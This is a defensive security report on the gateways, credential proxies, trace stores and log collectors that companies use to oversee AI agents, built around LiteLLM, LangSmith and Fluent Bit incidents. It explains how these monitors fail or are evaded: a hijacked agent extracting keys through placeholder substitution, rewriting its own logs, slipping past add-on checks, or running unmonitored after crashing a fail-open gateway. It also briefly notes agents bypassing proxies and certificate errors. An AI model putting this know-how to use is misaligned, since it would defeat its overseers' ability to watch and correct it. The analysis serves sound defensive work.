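The finding that nine of 428 gateways injected malicious code is weak evidence about the gateway a company runs to oversee its own agents. *The Cost of Proxies* notes that the sample came from the part of the market most likely to have problems. The rate is uncertain even for paid resellers, since one malicious gateway out of 28 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. A company also has little reason to attack its own agents, whereas an anonymous reseller may profit from stolen keys.

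An employer's gateway also holds every prompt and reply as plaintext and can change them, so an intruder, a dishonest administrator or a compromised supplier could do everything the malicious resellers did. Attackers already target software that companies run themselves. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed gateways that use the open-source program LiteLLM, and *Худший кошмар параноика стал реальностью* (Antipov, 2026) reports a flaw in the same program that let attackers replace a model's replies with their own code.

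The results for agents apply more directly to gateways that companies run for their own agents, because Fu and colleagues' test did not depend on who ran the gateway. An agent that executes commands altered by a reseller's gateway will also execute commands altered by its own company's gateway.

### Copying traffic and altering it

If the agent program talks to the provider directly and only sends copies to a recorder, an intruder in the recorder can read the messages but cannot alter the replies. A gateway passes the replies to the agent, so an intruder who controls it can alter them even if the company uses the gateway only for logging.

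Some monitors need to block actions but not change them. Such a monitor could receive a copy of each proposed command and return only "allow" or "refuse" to a small program on the agent's machine, which would enforce the decision. An attacker who compromised the monitor could approve a harmful command that the model had proposed, or stop the agent from working, but could not write a new command. The table lists the minimum permissions that common oversight tasks require.

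| Task | Power the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Keep a record, investigate incidents, measure use | Copy |
| Alert a person to suspicious behaviour | Copy |
| Stop a command before it runs | Copy and refuse |
| Enforce a spending limit | Copy and refuse |
| Add the provider's key to a request | Alter the request's headers |
| Remove secrets or personal data from prompts | Alter the request's content |
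| Translate between different providers' formats | Alter requests and replies |

Only translation needs the power to alter replies, and translation is more a convenience for developers than a form of oversight. Removing secrets from prompts requires altering the prompts, but a program on the developer's machine can do this before the request leaves the machine. The shared gateway then never receives the secrets, although the local program must also be trusted to keep them confidential.

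## What happens when gateway software is compromised or fails

A gateway that adds a provider's key to each request has to store that key, and a gateway that serves a whole company may store all the company's keys. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, and researchers found a series of flaws in it. Its developers have also described several outages that involved no attacker.

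### Why companies take keys away from agents

Credential injection protects keys from an attacker who hijacks an agent, because the agent never holds them. Docker's *Credentials* explains how this works in Docker's sandboxes. For the agent working on issue 412, the steps would be:

1. The developer saves the code host's access token in the encrypted keychain of their own computer, outside the sandbox.
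2. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would normally contain the token contains a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed".
3. The agent runs a tool that reads the variable and puts the placeholder in the header of its request.
4. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, recognises the code host's domain, looks up the real token and overwrites the header.
5. The code host receives an ordinary authenticated request and sends its reply back through the proxy.

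If issue 412 contains hidden instructions to send the token to an attacker's server, the attacker receives the words "proxy-managed" instead of a working token.

But a hijacked agent can still use the token. Issue 412 could contain instructions to copy private code into a public project on the same host, and if the agent followed them, the proxy would add the real token to that request too. The possible damage depends on what the token permits. For GitHub, Docker suggests passing in the developer's existing command-line token. This is convenient, but it usually gives the agent access to every project the developer can change. A token limited to one project would be much safer.

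Similarly, programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with an SSH key but cannot copy the private key. A hijacked agent could still sign a malicious change in the developer's name, and the signature would remain valid after the sandbox was gone.

Docker also has an experimental option that replaces a placeholder anywhere in a request to a chosen domain, including the body. This may let an agent obtain the real key. If the domain belongs to a service that stores text, the agent could post a comment containing the placeholder, let the proxy replace it with the key, and then read the comment back. Docker recommends the header method where possible, but because it is easier to set up, not because of this risk.

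Company gateways also keep model providers' keys from users. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that each LiteLLM user has a virtual key, which the gateway looks up to decide what that user may do. Unlike Docker's placeholder, a stolen virtual key works for anyone who can reach the gateway, but an administrator can cancel it without changing the provider's key.

The drawback is that one process holds all the real keys. Docker's proxy holds one developer's keys, while LiteLLM can hold a key for every provider a company uses. LiteLLM also holds the user database and the administrator's login, according to Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*. An attacker who controls the gateway can copy all the keys it holds, whereas hijacking an agent only lets them use a few through the proxy.

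### The malicious releases of March 2026

The first exposure of keys that spring came from a bug rather than an attack. On 18 March, LiteLLM reported a bug in its guardrails, which are checks that a gateway runs on prompts and replies. If a company's custom guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could log the request with its headers, including API keys in plain text. The keys could then reach the spending logs and the company's tracing system, where anyone with access to those records could read them.

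On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were available for about 40 minutes. Both versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The security company Corgea (2026) explains that version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when a program loaded part of the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also ran it whenever Python started, so it could steal secrets even if nobody used LiteLLM after installing it.

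LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that their build system used to check LiteLLM's code. The same campaign had also targeted Trivy. The scanner probably gave the attackers the means to publish malicious copies of LiteLLM. Customers who used the official Docker image avoided them because the image specifies the exact version of each component.

The number of organisations that lost secrets is hard to determine. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports 46,996 direct downloads in 46 minutes, but automated build systems can download a package many times for one company. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines.

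The headline overstates LiteLLM's role by attributing all of these to it. Corgea gives similar totals, along with another firm's count of 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations, but explains that the figures cover a wider campaign by the same attackers. Many of the organisations probably lost their secrets earlier, through Trivy. The figures also count what was exposed, and nobody has shown that the attackers used every credential.

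### Flaws in LiteLLM

After the March attack, LiteLLM hired outside auditors and started paying researchers for reports of serious flaws. In April it disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-35029, that let users with read-only accounts change the gateway's configuration. Zenity Labs reproduced an attack in which the attacker pointed the setting for the dashboard's logo at a file of secrets. The attacker then requested the logo, which didn't require a login, and the gateway sent the file.

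Another flaw, CVE-2026-42208, let an attacker inject database commands through the gateway's API key check. In June, Obsidian Security described a further chain of flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server.

Attackers were looking for LiteLLM gateways throughout this period. From February to June, Zenity Labs recorded about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to the administrative functions of decoy gateways. The first attempts to change the configuration came on 7 April, the day after CVE-2026-35029 became public. But the attackers overwhelmingly used no key or a default one such as "sk-1234", and Zenity Labs saw none using a read-only account. They seem to have been looking mostly for gateways that anyone could enter, where they would have had little need for the flaw.

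*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) shows that poorly secured gateways were common. The cloud security company Wiz finds the gateway software LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it examines. It tested 3,074 internet-facing gateways, and 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no login. When a company had not set up a login, LiteLLM made every visitor an administrator. The rate probably does not apply to gateways on private networks, which are more likely to have careful owners, and a few of the public ones may have been decoys.

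Wiz also found a flaw, CVE-2026-59821, in one of LiteLLM's oversight features. Administrators can write custom guardrails in Python, which the gateway runs to oversee what models receive and produce. The flaw let an attacker with an administrator's key run code with full control of the machine. On a gateway that accepted the default key, anyone on the internet could do so.

LiteLLM has fixed that flaw, but not a related weakness in a feature that forwards requests to any web address. Shriki explains that an administrator can use this feature to steal the server's cloud credentials. LiteLLM does not consider this a vulnerability because it requires an administrator's key, but if a company has not changed the default key, anyone who knows that key could do the same.

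In October, the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway: CVE-2026-35029, which had been public since April, and CVE-2026-59823 (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that an attacker could use the newer flaw to redirect the gateway's requests to another server and capture the providers' keys. Check Point also found that an attacker could use the older flaw to make the gateway download and run malicious code. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck told Palmer that these were familiar errors, such as a missing permission check, but that centralised access makes gateways especially valuable targets.

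### How attackers published the October release

A week after Check Point's report, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of how this happened.

On 27 May, someone mistakenly added a configuration file containing a master key to one of the company's public code repositories. The key gave access to an experimental platform for running agents that proposed changes to code on GitHub. The company quickly noticed the error, removed the file and identified the keys it needed to revoke, but did not revoke the master key.

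On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and take the GitHub token that its agents used. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token came from the account that owned all of LiteLLM's repositories, and nobody had limited its permissions. The token also bypassed the extra identity checks that GitHub normally requires for sensitive changes, because GitHub issues this type of token after the user has passed them.

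The attacker then added automated jobs to LiteLLM's internal repositories. These jobs sent out the build system's secrets, including two engineers' tokens, which let the attacker propose a change under one name and approve it under the other. The repository that controls releases had stricter rules. The attacker failed to get a change approved there, but eventually used the owner's token to switch those rules off.

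Releases normally also needed approval from a special account on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a new version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. The attack would therefore probably have been possible under the original rule, though it would have been more conspicuous.

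The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. PyPI had stopped offering it by 13:23, a little over 100 minutes later. Its container images stayed available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. LiteLLM had started signing its container images after the March attack, but the signatures didn't protect users because LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version.

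*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes malicious code that ran whenever Python started, as in March. It took browser passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys and the provider keys in a gateway's database. It also contacted a server every hour for new code to run. The malicious code was not in the public source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it.

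Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of LiteLLM version 1.107.0 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). According to Woollacott, LiteLLM usually gets 97 million downloads a month, which is about 230,000 in the time that version was on PyPI, so most installations during that time probably used other versions. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

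### Which parts of the attack were specific to gateways

Most of the steps could have happened to any software company, but two depended on what gateways and agent platforms do.

| Step in the October attack | Could it happen with other software? |
|---|---|
| The company published a key and did not revoke it | Yes |
| An agent platform stored a token with far more access than its agents needed | Yes, but agents' need for credentials makes it more likely |
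| The build system's secrets included engineers' tokens | Yes |
| The company relaxed its approval rule | Yes |
| Malicious code ran whenever Python started | Yes, with any Python package |
| The malicious code took providers' keys from the gateway's database | No, this requires a gateway or a similar store of keys |

The agent platform was a small example of the risk of storing credentials centrally. A key to one experimental service gave the attacker control of all the company's repositories, because the service held the owner's token. If the token had only allowed proposing changes to a few repositories, the attacker would have needed another way to publish a release.

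The malicious code was also worse for customers than it would have been in, say, a charting library. A developer's machine usually contains that developer's keys, but a gateway can contain keys for the whole company. The October version mainly stole credentials, but its backdoor could run any code, so an attacker could have used it to rewrite models' replies, as the dishonest resellers did.

Waiting a day before installing each new version would have avoided the malicious versions in both attacks, but waiting also leaves users exposed to flaws that an update would fix. Zenity Labs recorded the first attempts to change its decoys' configuration only a day after LiteLLM published the flaw. The best compromise is probably to delay routine updates and install security fixes promptly, after checking them in an isolated environment that contains no real keys.

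LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them, so that users have more time to install them. It reasons that attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack from a public fix. Users outside the private programme would wait longer for those fixes, although attackers would also have less information about the flaws.

### The SolarWinds attack

Attackers had previously used monitoring software to reach its customers. SolarWinds makes Orion, which IT departments use to monitor their networks. The US government concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's build system and added a backdoor to Orion updates that SolarWinds released from March 2020.

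SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed these updates. The attackers chose far fewer to break into further, which the White House later put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Orion was useful to the attackers because it connects to many devices on a network and often stores the credentials for managing them. Administrators also expect it to generate a lot of network traffic.

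In both the Orion attack and the October release of LiteLLM, attackers added malicious code through the system that built the product, and the company signed the result. But the Orion backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, and its messages resembled Orion's normal traffic. Nobody publicly identified it until December 2020. LiteLLM noticed its malicious release in less than two hours, partly because the attackers tried to take everything at once.

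A patient attacker could do more damage through a gateway. Gateways normally send large amounts of text to outside companies, so an occasional copy sent to one more address might go unnoticed for months. Waiting a day to update would not protect a gateway's customers from such an attacker, just as it would not have protected Orion's customers.

### Outages without an attacker

Monitoring software can also cause serious damage through ordinary errors. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Falcon, its product for detecting attacks on computers. Falcon runs partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's analysis found that the new file required 21 input values, while the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it crashed Windows.

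CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them individually. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but not files of this kind.

A single gateway failure can stop every agent that depends on it. But a gateway usually runs as a separate program, so its failure is easier to repair than a crash like CrowdStrike's. It cannot crash the agents' machines in that way, and the agents can reconnect once someone restarts it. Sensors that use eBPF are also less likely to cause such a crash, because Linux checks each eBPF program before running it in the kernel.

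In April, brief database problems caused complete outages of several customers' LiteLLM gateways. When a gateway lost contact with its database, the whole program froze while it tried to reconnect, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. Kubernetes, the system that managed the gateways, received no answer to its health checks and shut them down.

In September, a customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory over three days, and thousands of requests failed. LiteLLM traced the problem to a change meant to keep credentials out of its records of failed requests. The change passed the records through a function that copied them in a way that roughly doubled their size with every retry, and one process grew to 61 gigabytes. The outage also required a model provider and a storage system to fail at the same time, which helps explain why testing had missed the bug.

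### Failing open and failing closed

A monitor fails closed if it blocks actions it cannot check, and fails open if it lets them through. Lampson and colleagues called failing closed "fail-secure".

One of the flaws Wiz found, CVE-2026-59822, made LiteLLM's login fail open. The gateway can connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Some users log in with a LiteLLM key, and others use a token from an outside service such as GitHub, which is supposed to check it. When LiteLLM did not recognise a token, it treated the token as one for an outside service and opened a session, even if the token was just the letter "a".

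The attacker could then use any tool the company had made available to all users, and so might be able to search a database or write to code repositories. Shriki reports that attackers have exploited the flaw. According to Corgea, LiteLLM's fix allows unrecognised tokens only for tools that use this kind of login. The gateway now refuses a request if it cannot identify the tool.

A monitor can also fail open without anyone noticing. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes how a routine update in June stopped the company from charging customers for six and a half days. Its agents worked normally, and its model providers kept billing it. The company had many alerts for unusually high spending but none for spending that fell to zero, and an engineer found the problem by chance.

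The same thing could happen to a security log. If logging stops, an overseer who only receives alerts about suspicious actions will receive none, and may assume there were no suspicious actions. One way to detect the failure is to compare the number of requests in the gateway's log with the number on the provider's bill, since the bill does not depend on the gateway's records.

Suppose a company runs 500 agents that each make three requests a minute, and its gateway is unavailable for 20 minutes. If the gateway fails closed, 30,000 requests do not reach the model, and the company loses about 167 hours of agents' work. If it fails open, the agents make those 30,000 requests without logs, spending limits or guardrails. An attacker who knew that the gateway fails open could crash it and then use a hijacked agent without being monitored.

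For many agents, failing closed (stopping the agent when the gateway fails) does less harm than failing open (letting it run without the gateway). Most of an agent's progress is in its list of messages, which the agent program can save and send again later. But an interruption can leave a task half done, for example when an agent has moved only some of a database's records. Failing closed is also a poor choice for agents that respond to emergencies, because an attacker could stop them by crashing the gateway.

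When a model gateway fails closed, the agent receives no new instructions from the model, so it cannot look for a way around the failure. If an egress proxy fails closed and blocks the agent's web traffic, however, the agent may still reach its model by another route. The model can then keep proposing actions and may try to bypass the proxy, as some agents bypassed certificate errors.

Credential injection limits the choice further, because agents without a provider's key cannot call the provider directly when the gateway is down, even if the company wants them to continue. Giving the agents spare keys would remove the protection the gateway was meant to provide. A second gateway would keep the agents running but give attackers another place to steal the keys from. If it ran the same software, one faulty update could stop both gateways.

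Even while a gateway is running, one of its functions can fail. The consequences differ enough that a company should choose separately for each.

| Function that fails | If it fails closed | If it fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Login | No agent can use the gateway | Strangers may use the company's keys and tools |
| Guardrails | Harmless requests wait along with harmful ones | Agents receive prompts and replies that nothing has checked |
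| Spending limits | Agents stop, even if they are within budget | A faulty or hijacked agent can run up a large bill |
| Logging | Agents stop because a storage system is down | Agents act without leaving a record at the gateway |

Login should nearly always fail closed, because failing open exposes the company to anyone who can reach the gateway. If the main log store is unavailable, the gateway can save records on its own disk and block requests only if the disk fills up. The saved records may contain prompts and keys, so the disk needs the same protection as the log store.

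## Logs and traces as a target

A company that wants to review what its agents did needs a logging pipeline. Tracing code in the agent program records each event, a program called a collector forwards it, and a central store keeps it for people to search. The pipeline adds risk because it stores secrets, processes text that attackers may have written, and holds evidence that someone may want to change. These problems need separate defences. Encrypting the store does not prevent an attack on the collector, and even if the collector is secure, customers' data is exposed when too many people can read the store.

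### What one trace contains

Suppose the agent working on issue 412 queries the company's customer database to find out how the affected customer's account is set up, and the database returns 40 rows. A trace of the task could contain all of them.

| Part of the trace | Example | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions for using the database | Internal rules and the names of systems |
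| User's request | A question about why the customer's export fails | A bug that the company has not fixed yet |
| Tool call | A database query containing the customer's email address | The structure of the database, and personal data |
| Error message | A failed first attempt, with the database's address and password | A working login |
| Tool result | 40 rows of names, addresses and support notes | The customer data itself |
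| Model's reply | A summary of the customer's problem | The same data in different words |
| Metadata | Time, user, model and cost | Who works on what, and when |

A database's own log often contains the queries but seldom the rows they return. An agent's trace contains both, because the model needs the rows to choose its next action. Miggo Security, which found a flaw in a popular trace store, warns that traces can expose database queries, customer records and source code. It adds that traces often keep these raw details for debugging, even when the store can mask some inputs and outputs.

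The same rows can also appear many times in a trace, because some tracing code records the model's full input on every call. If a task takes 20 model calls and the rows arrive after the third, the trace contains them once as a tool result and again in the inputs of the 17 later calls. Deleting only the tool result leaves those 17 copies in the trace.

Credential injection can keep the database password out of the trace, but the database rows still end up in it because the agent has to read them to do its work.

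### How a link could expose a company's traces

LangSmith, a service from the company LangChain, stores traces and lets developers search them. According to Miggo Security, LangSmith handles nearly a billion events a day. On 1 December 2025, Miggo told LangChain about a flaw, CVE-2026-25750, that could give an attacker access to a user's account.

The flaw was in LangSmith Studio, a web interface that let developers choose which server it fetched data from. Studio did not check whether the user trusted that server. A crafted link could therefore make a logged-in user's browser send an attacker's server the session token that proves the user has logged in. The attacker could then read every trace the user could read, without needing a password. Miggo notes that the attacker could also have changed settings, or destroyed evidence by deleting projects.

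MITRE's *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public CVE list, rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10. The stolen tokens expired after five minutes, but a script can copy many traces in that time, and an attacker could get another token if the user clicked again. The flaw affected LangChain's cloud service and the copies that customers ran themselves. LangChain had fixed both by 20 December and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Studio now sends tokens only to servers that the user has approved in advance.

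This was an ordinary web bug that would have been serious in many other services. It was worse in a trace store because the agents had already copied customer data there. An attacker could get the 40 customer rows from the traces without breaking into the customer database or persuading an agent to query it.

Because LangChain hosted all its cloud customers' traces centrally, every cloud customer was vulnerable at the same time, but one fix protected them all. Companies that ran their own copies of the software kept their traces off LangChain's servers but remained vulnerable until they installed the update.

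### Why redaction misses things

A company can limit what a thief would get by redacting traces, which means removing sensitive content before storing them. LangSmith's tracing library has a setting that hides the model's outputs, but another 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-41182, left much of that text in the traces even when the setting was on.

The problem affected streamed replies, which a model sends in small pieces as it generates them. *CVE-2026-41182 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that LangSmith's library recorded each piece as a separate event. The redaction code processed the input and output fields but not the list of events, so anyone who could read the trace could reassemble the reply. An administrator who tested the setting by checking the output field would probably have concluded that it worked. LangChain fixed the flaw in later versions of its Python and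 JavaScript libraries.

A filter that searches for particular secrets is harder to get right than a setting that hides everything, which only has to cover every field. The same secret can take many forms. For example, a filter might look for a provider's key by its prefix and length. If a streamed reply splits the key across a dozen pieces, no single piece matches, so the filter has to join them before it searches. The filter can also miss the key if an agent compresses or encodes a file that contains it, or takes a screenshot of it. Many sensitive facts have no recognisable format, such as a customer's illness mentioned in a support note.

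Even a very good filter leaves some secrets behind. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 traces a day, 5% of them contain one secret each, and the filter removes 99% of those secrets. Five secrets a day still reach the store, which will hold 150 of them if the company keeps traces for 30 days and 915 if it keeps them for 183 days. Replacing passwords regularly makes the older ones useless to a thief, but it doesn't protect information that can't be replaced, such as customers' medical histories.

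LangSmith's redaction code cleaned the fields on a list and stored everything else, so a field added in a later version would be stored unredacted unless someone also added it to the list. The opposite approach is to list the fields the company wants to keep and drop the rest. A new field, such as a list of streamed events, would then be missing from the traces until somebody approved it. This makes redaction fail closed, but developers will sometimes find that a detail they need for debugging was never stored.

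Removing too much data from traces also makes them less useful to an overseer. If every customer's email address becomes the word "redacted", an investigator cannot tell whether an agent looked up one customer 40 times or 40 different customers. The tracing code could instead replace each address with a keyed hash, a string computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always produces the same string, so the investigator can count customers without learning who they are. An ordinary hash, which uses no secret key, would be a poor substitute because an attacker could hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches.

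Miggo recommends removing sensitive data before it reaches the monitoring service. The redaction code then runs in the agent's own environment and needs testing like any other code. LiteLLM's outage in September, for example, began with a change meant to keep credentials out of its records.

### Log4Shell

Attackers can also target logging software through the text it records. The best-known case is Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that security researchers disclosed in December 2021. Verdict reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described it as potentially the most severe vulnerability in years.

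The logging library Log4j searched messages for a special notation and replaced it with values that it looked up. One kind of lookup could load code from another server, so an outsider who got a suitable string into the log could run code on the machine doing the logging. Getting a string into a log is easy, because programs routinely record usernames, web addresses and search terms. Even a failed login could give an attacker control if the server logged the username.

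Log4j was part of so many products that their owners often did not know they had it. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board called the flaw "endemic" and expected its effects to last "a decade or longer", according to PortSwigger's *'Endemic' Log4j bug set to persist in the wild*.

Agent traces contain far more text from outsiders than most logs do, though nothing suggests that today's agent tracing tools have the same bug. An ordinary web server might log the address of issue 412, while an agent's trace contains the whole issue, along with any web pages and emails the agent read. Every program that parses, displays or forwards those traces has to handle that text safely.

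Pirch and colleagues note that current language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, so text in a log can also influence a model that reads it.

### Flaws in tracing code

Two flaws in LangSmith's library show how tracing code can give outsiders new access to the server it runs on. Both affected TracingMiddleware, a component that reads tracing information from incoming requests to connect the traces of services that call one another.

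OSV's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026) explains that the earlier flaw, CVE-2026-25528, let an incoming request add a destination for copies of the trace. An outsider could therefore receive prompts and replies on their own server without logging in to LangSmith. The risk applied to services that accepted tracing information from untrusted traffic. Since the fix, incoming requests cannot set destinations or credentials.

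The later flaw, CVE-2026-59152, exposed data unrelated to the agent's work. A request could make the server read any file its permissions allowed and upload it to LangSmith as a trace attachment. In some deployments, the request did not require a login. GitLab's *GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8* (2026), an advisory dated 19 June, rates the severity at 7.7 out of 10. LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.8.18.

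The attacker also needed permission to read the company's traces, which makes the flaw harder for a stranger to use. NVD's *CVE-2026-59152 Detail* gives the example of a contractor or a colleague's compromised account. A company might let a contractor read traces to improve an agent's prompts. The flaw could have let that contractor obtain private keys from the server as well, which is much more access than the company's settings indicated.

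### Flaws in a log collector

Fluent Bit is an open-source log collector that runs on many cloud servers. It gathers records from programs and containers, tags each record, and uses the tags to route them. To do this, it needs access to a lot of sensitive data, and it often accepts records over the network.

In 2024, while examining a cloud service, the security company Tenable found that it could reach the service's internal logging systems, including several copies of Fluent Bit. According to TechTarget, Tenable believed this access alone could have leaked information between customers. While testing Fluent Bit separately, the researchers also found a bug that corrupted its memory.

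A year later, *Critical Vulnerabilities in FluentBit Expose Cloud Environments to Remote Takeover* (Katz, 2025) described five more flaws that the company Oligo Security had found. Several involved the tags that Fluent Bit uses to route records. In some configurations, an outsider could choose a record's tag and so control where Fluent Bit sent it. If Fluent Bit also used tags to name its output files, the outsider could overwrite other files on the machine and perhaps run code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12972* lists all versions before 4.0.12 as affected by this file-writing flaw. According to Katz, the flaw had existed for more than eight years.

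Another flaw disabled the login on some Fluent Bit servers without warning. Administrators could protect a server with usernames and passwords, a shared key, or both. If they set only usernames and passwords, the server did not check them. Anyone who could reach it could then add false records, or send so many false alarms that a security team missed a real one.

The flaw most relevant to agents was in the Fluent Bit code that collects statistics about Docker containers. Anyone who could create containers could use the flaw to crash Fluent Bit or run their own code inside it. Many coding agents can create containers as part of their normal work. If such an agent shared a Docker host with a vulnerable copy of Fluent Bit, an attacker who hijacked the agent might have been able to take over the program that was recording the agent's activity.

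Katz reports that Fluent Bit has been deployed more than 15 billion times, though this seems to count downloads rather than running copies. Many running copies would not have been vulnerable to every flaw, because most of the flaws required particular settings. Amazon's cloud division helped coordinate the fixes and secured its own systems. Katz recommends fixed tags and file names, read-only configuration files, and running the collector without administrator rights. These measures would limit the damage from undiscovered flaws.

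### Records that an agent can rewrite

An attacker who has hijacked an agent may want to remove the evidence. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that malicious tools can overwrite. Of the agents they tested, only Nanobot withstood their attack on its logs. They had found no special protection for Nanobot's logs, but the sandbox they had switched on for it may explain the result.

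Some agents also check installed add-ons for dangerous code. Pirch and colleagues evaded this check on both agents where they could test it, OpenClaw and NemoClaw. OpenClaw's check recognised a risky function call only when it was formatted in the usual way. An overseer who relied on the check could therefore have seen a clean result for a malicious add-on.

The simplest improvement is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. Linux can apply this rule to a file, so that a tool running with the agent's ordinary permissions can add lines but not edit them. However, anyone with administrator rights, including an attacker who gains them, can switch the rule off. It is safer to send each entry immediately to another machine, using a login that can only add entries. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine would then also have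 to break into the other machine to change entries already sent.

An attacker can still add false entries to append-only storage. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend that only the agent's runtime, the program around the model, be able to write to the log. That works if the agent's tools run with fewer permissions than the runtime, but often they don't.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash chain lets an overseer detect changes even if they do not fully trust the storage. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces a different code, and finding two texts with the same code is practically impossible. Each entry's hash covers both the new event and the previous hash:

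hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the event, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ means joining the two. The table shows a log with three entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, agent reads issue 412 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, agent queries customer table and gets 40 rows | 7c1e | b204 |
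| 3 | 10:05, agent posts a comment on issue 412 | b204 | 93fa |

Suppose an attacker changes "40 rows" to "4 rows" in entry 2. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash will get a different value, perhaps 51d8, instead of b204. The attacker can replace b204 with 51d8, but entry 3's hash depends on b204, so it will no longer match. To hide the change, the attacker has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

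A program can do this very quickly, so the chain is useful only if the overseer keeps a recent hash somewhere the attacker cannot change it. If another machine received 93fa at 10:05, the rewritten log will end in a different value, and the overseer will know that someone changed it. The outside copy also reveals whether entries have been deleted from the end of the log. Without it, the attacker could delete entry 3, and the first two entries would still form a valid chain.

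How often a log sends its latest hash to another machine determines how much an attacker can rewrite without detection. If it sends a hash every hour, on the hour, an attacker who gains control at 10:50 can rewrite everything since 10:00. Sending a hash every minute reduces this to at most a minute's worth of entries.

A hash chain has other limits that more frequent copies do not remove. It shows that the log has changed but can't restore the original, so the overseer also needs a backup. It also doesn't keep the entries secret or show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it. An attacker who controls the tracing code can record a harmless command while the agent runs a harmful one, and a false record sent through a vulnerable Fluent Bit server would receive a valid hash.

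Most importantly, the chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent ran a command between 10:02 and 10:05 through a tool that the tracing code did not cover, the three entries would look the same. Numbering the entries does not help, because the missing event never got a number. The overseer needs a separate source to compare with the log, such as the code host's own record of requests or a sensor in the operating system.

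Hash chains also make deletion harder. If the customer in entry 2 asks the company to erase their data, removing the entry breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by storing the content separately and putting only a hash computed from the content and a random number into the chain. It can then delete the content and the random number. The chain can still be verified, and without the random number nobody can test guesses about the deleted content.

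### Why companies keep more than they need

Developers have good reasons to record everything. A model may respond differently to the same prompt, so rerunning a failed task may not reproduce the failure. Developers also can't know in advance which details an investigation will need, and full traces are useful for testing new models.

Slow attacks are a reason to keep logs longer. Nobody publicly identified the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion for about nine months, so a customer that deleted its logs after six months would have lost those from the first three months.

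The risks of keeping records are harder to notice than the problems caused by a missing trace, which are obvious as soon as an engineer cannot debug a failure. For example, a company may never notice that it is storing 18 copies of a customer's address unless someone steals them.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will add a legal reason to keep logs once its logging duties take effect. These duties cover only high-risk AI systems, which include many used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as some safety components of regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under these rules, but one that only fixes software bugs usually would not.

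The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and supervise its operation. The article lists what a log entry must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

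Article 19, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, particularly those on personal data.

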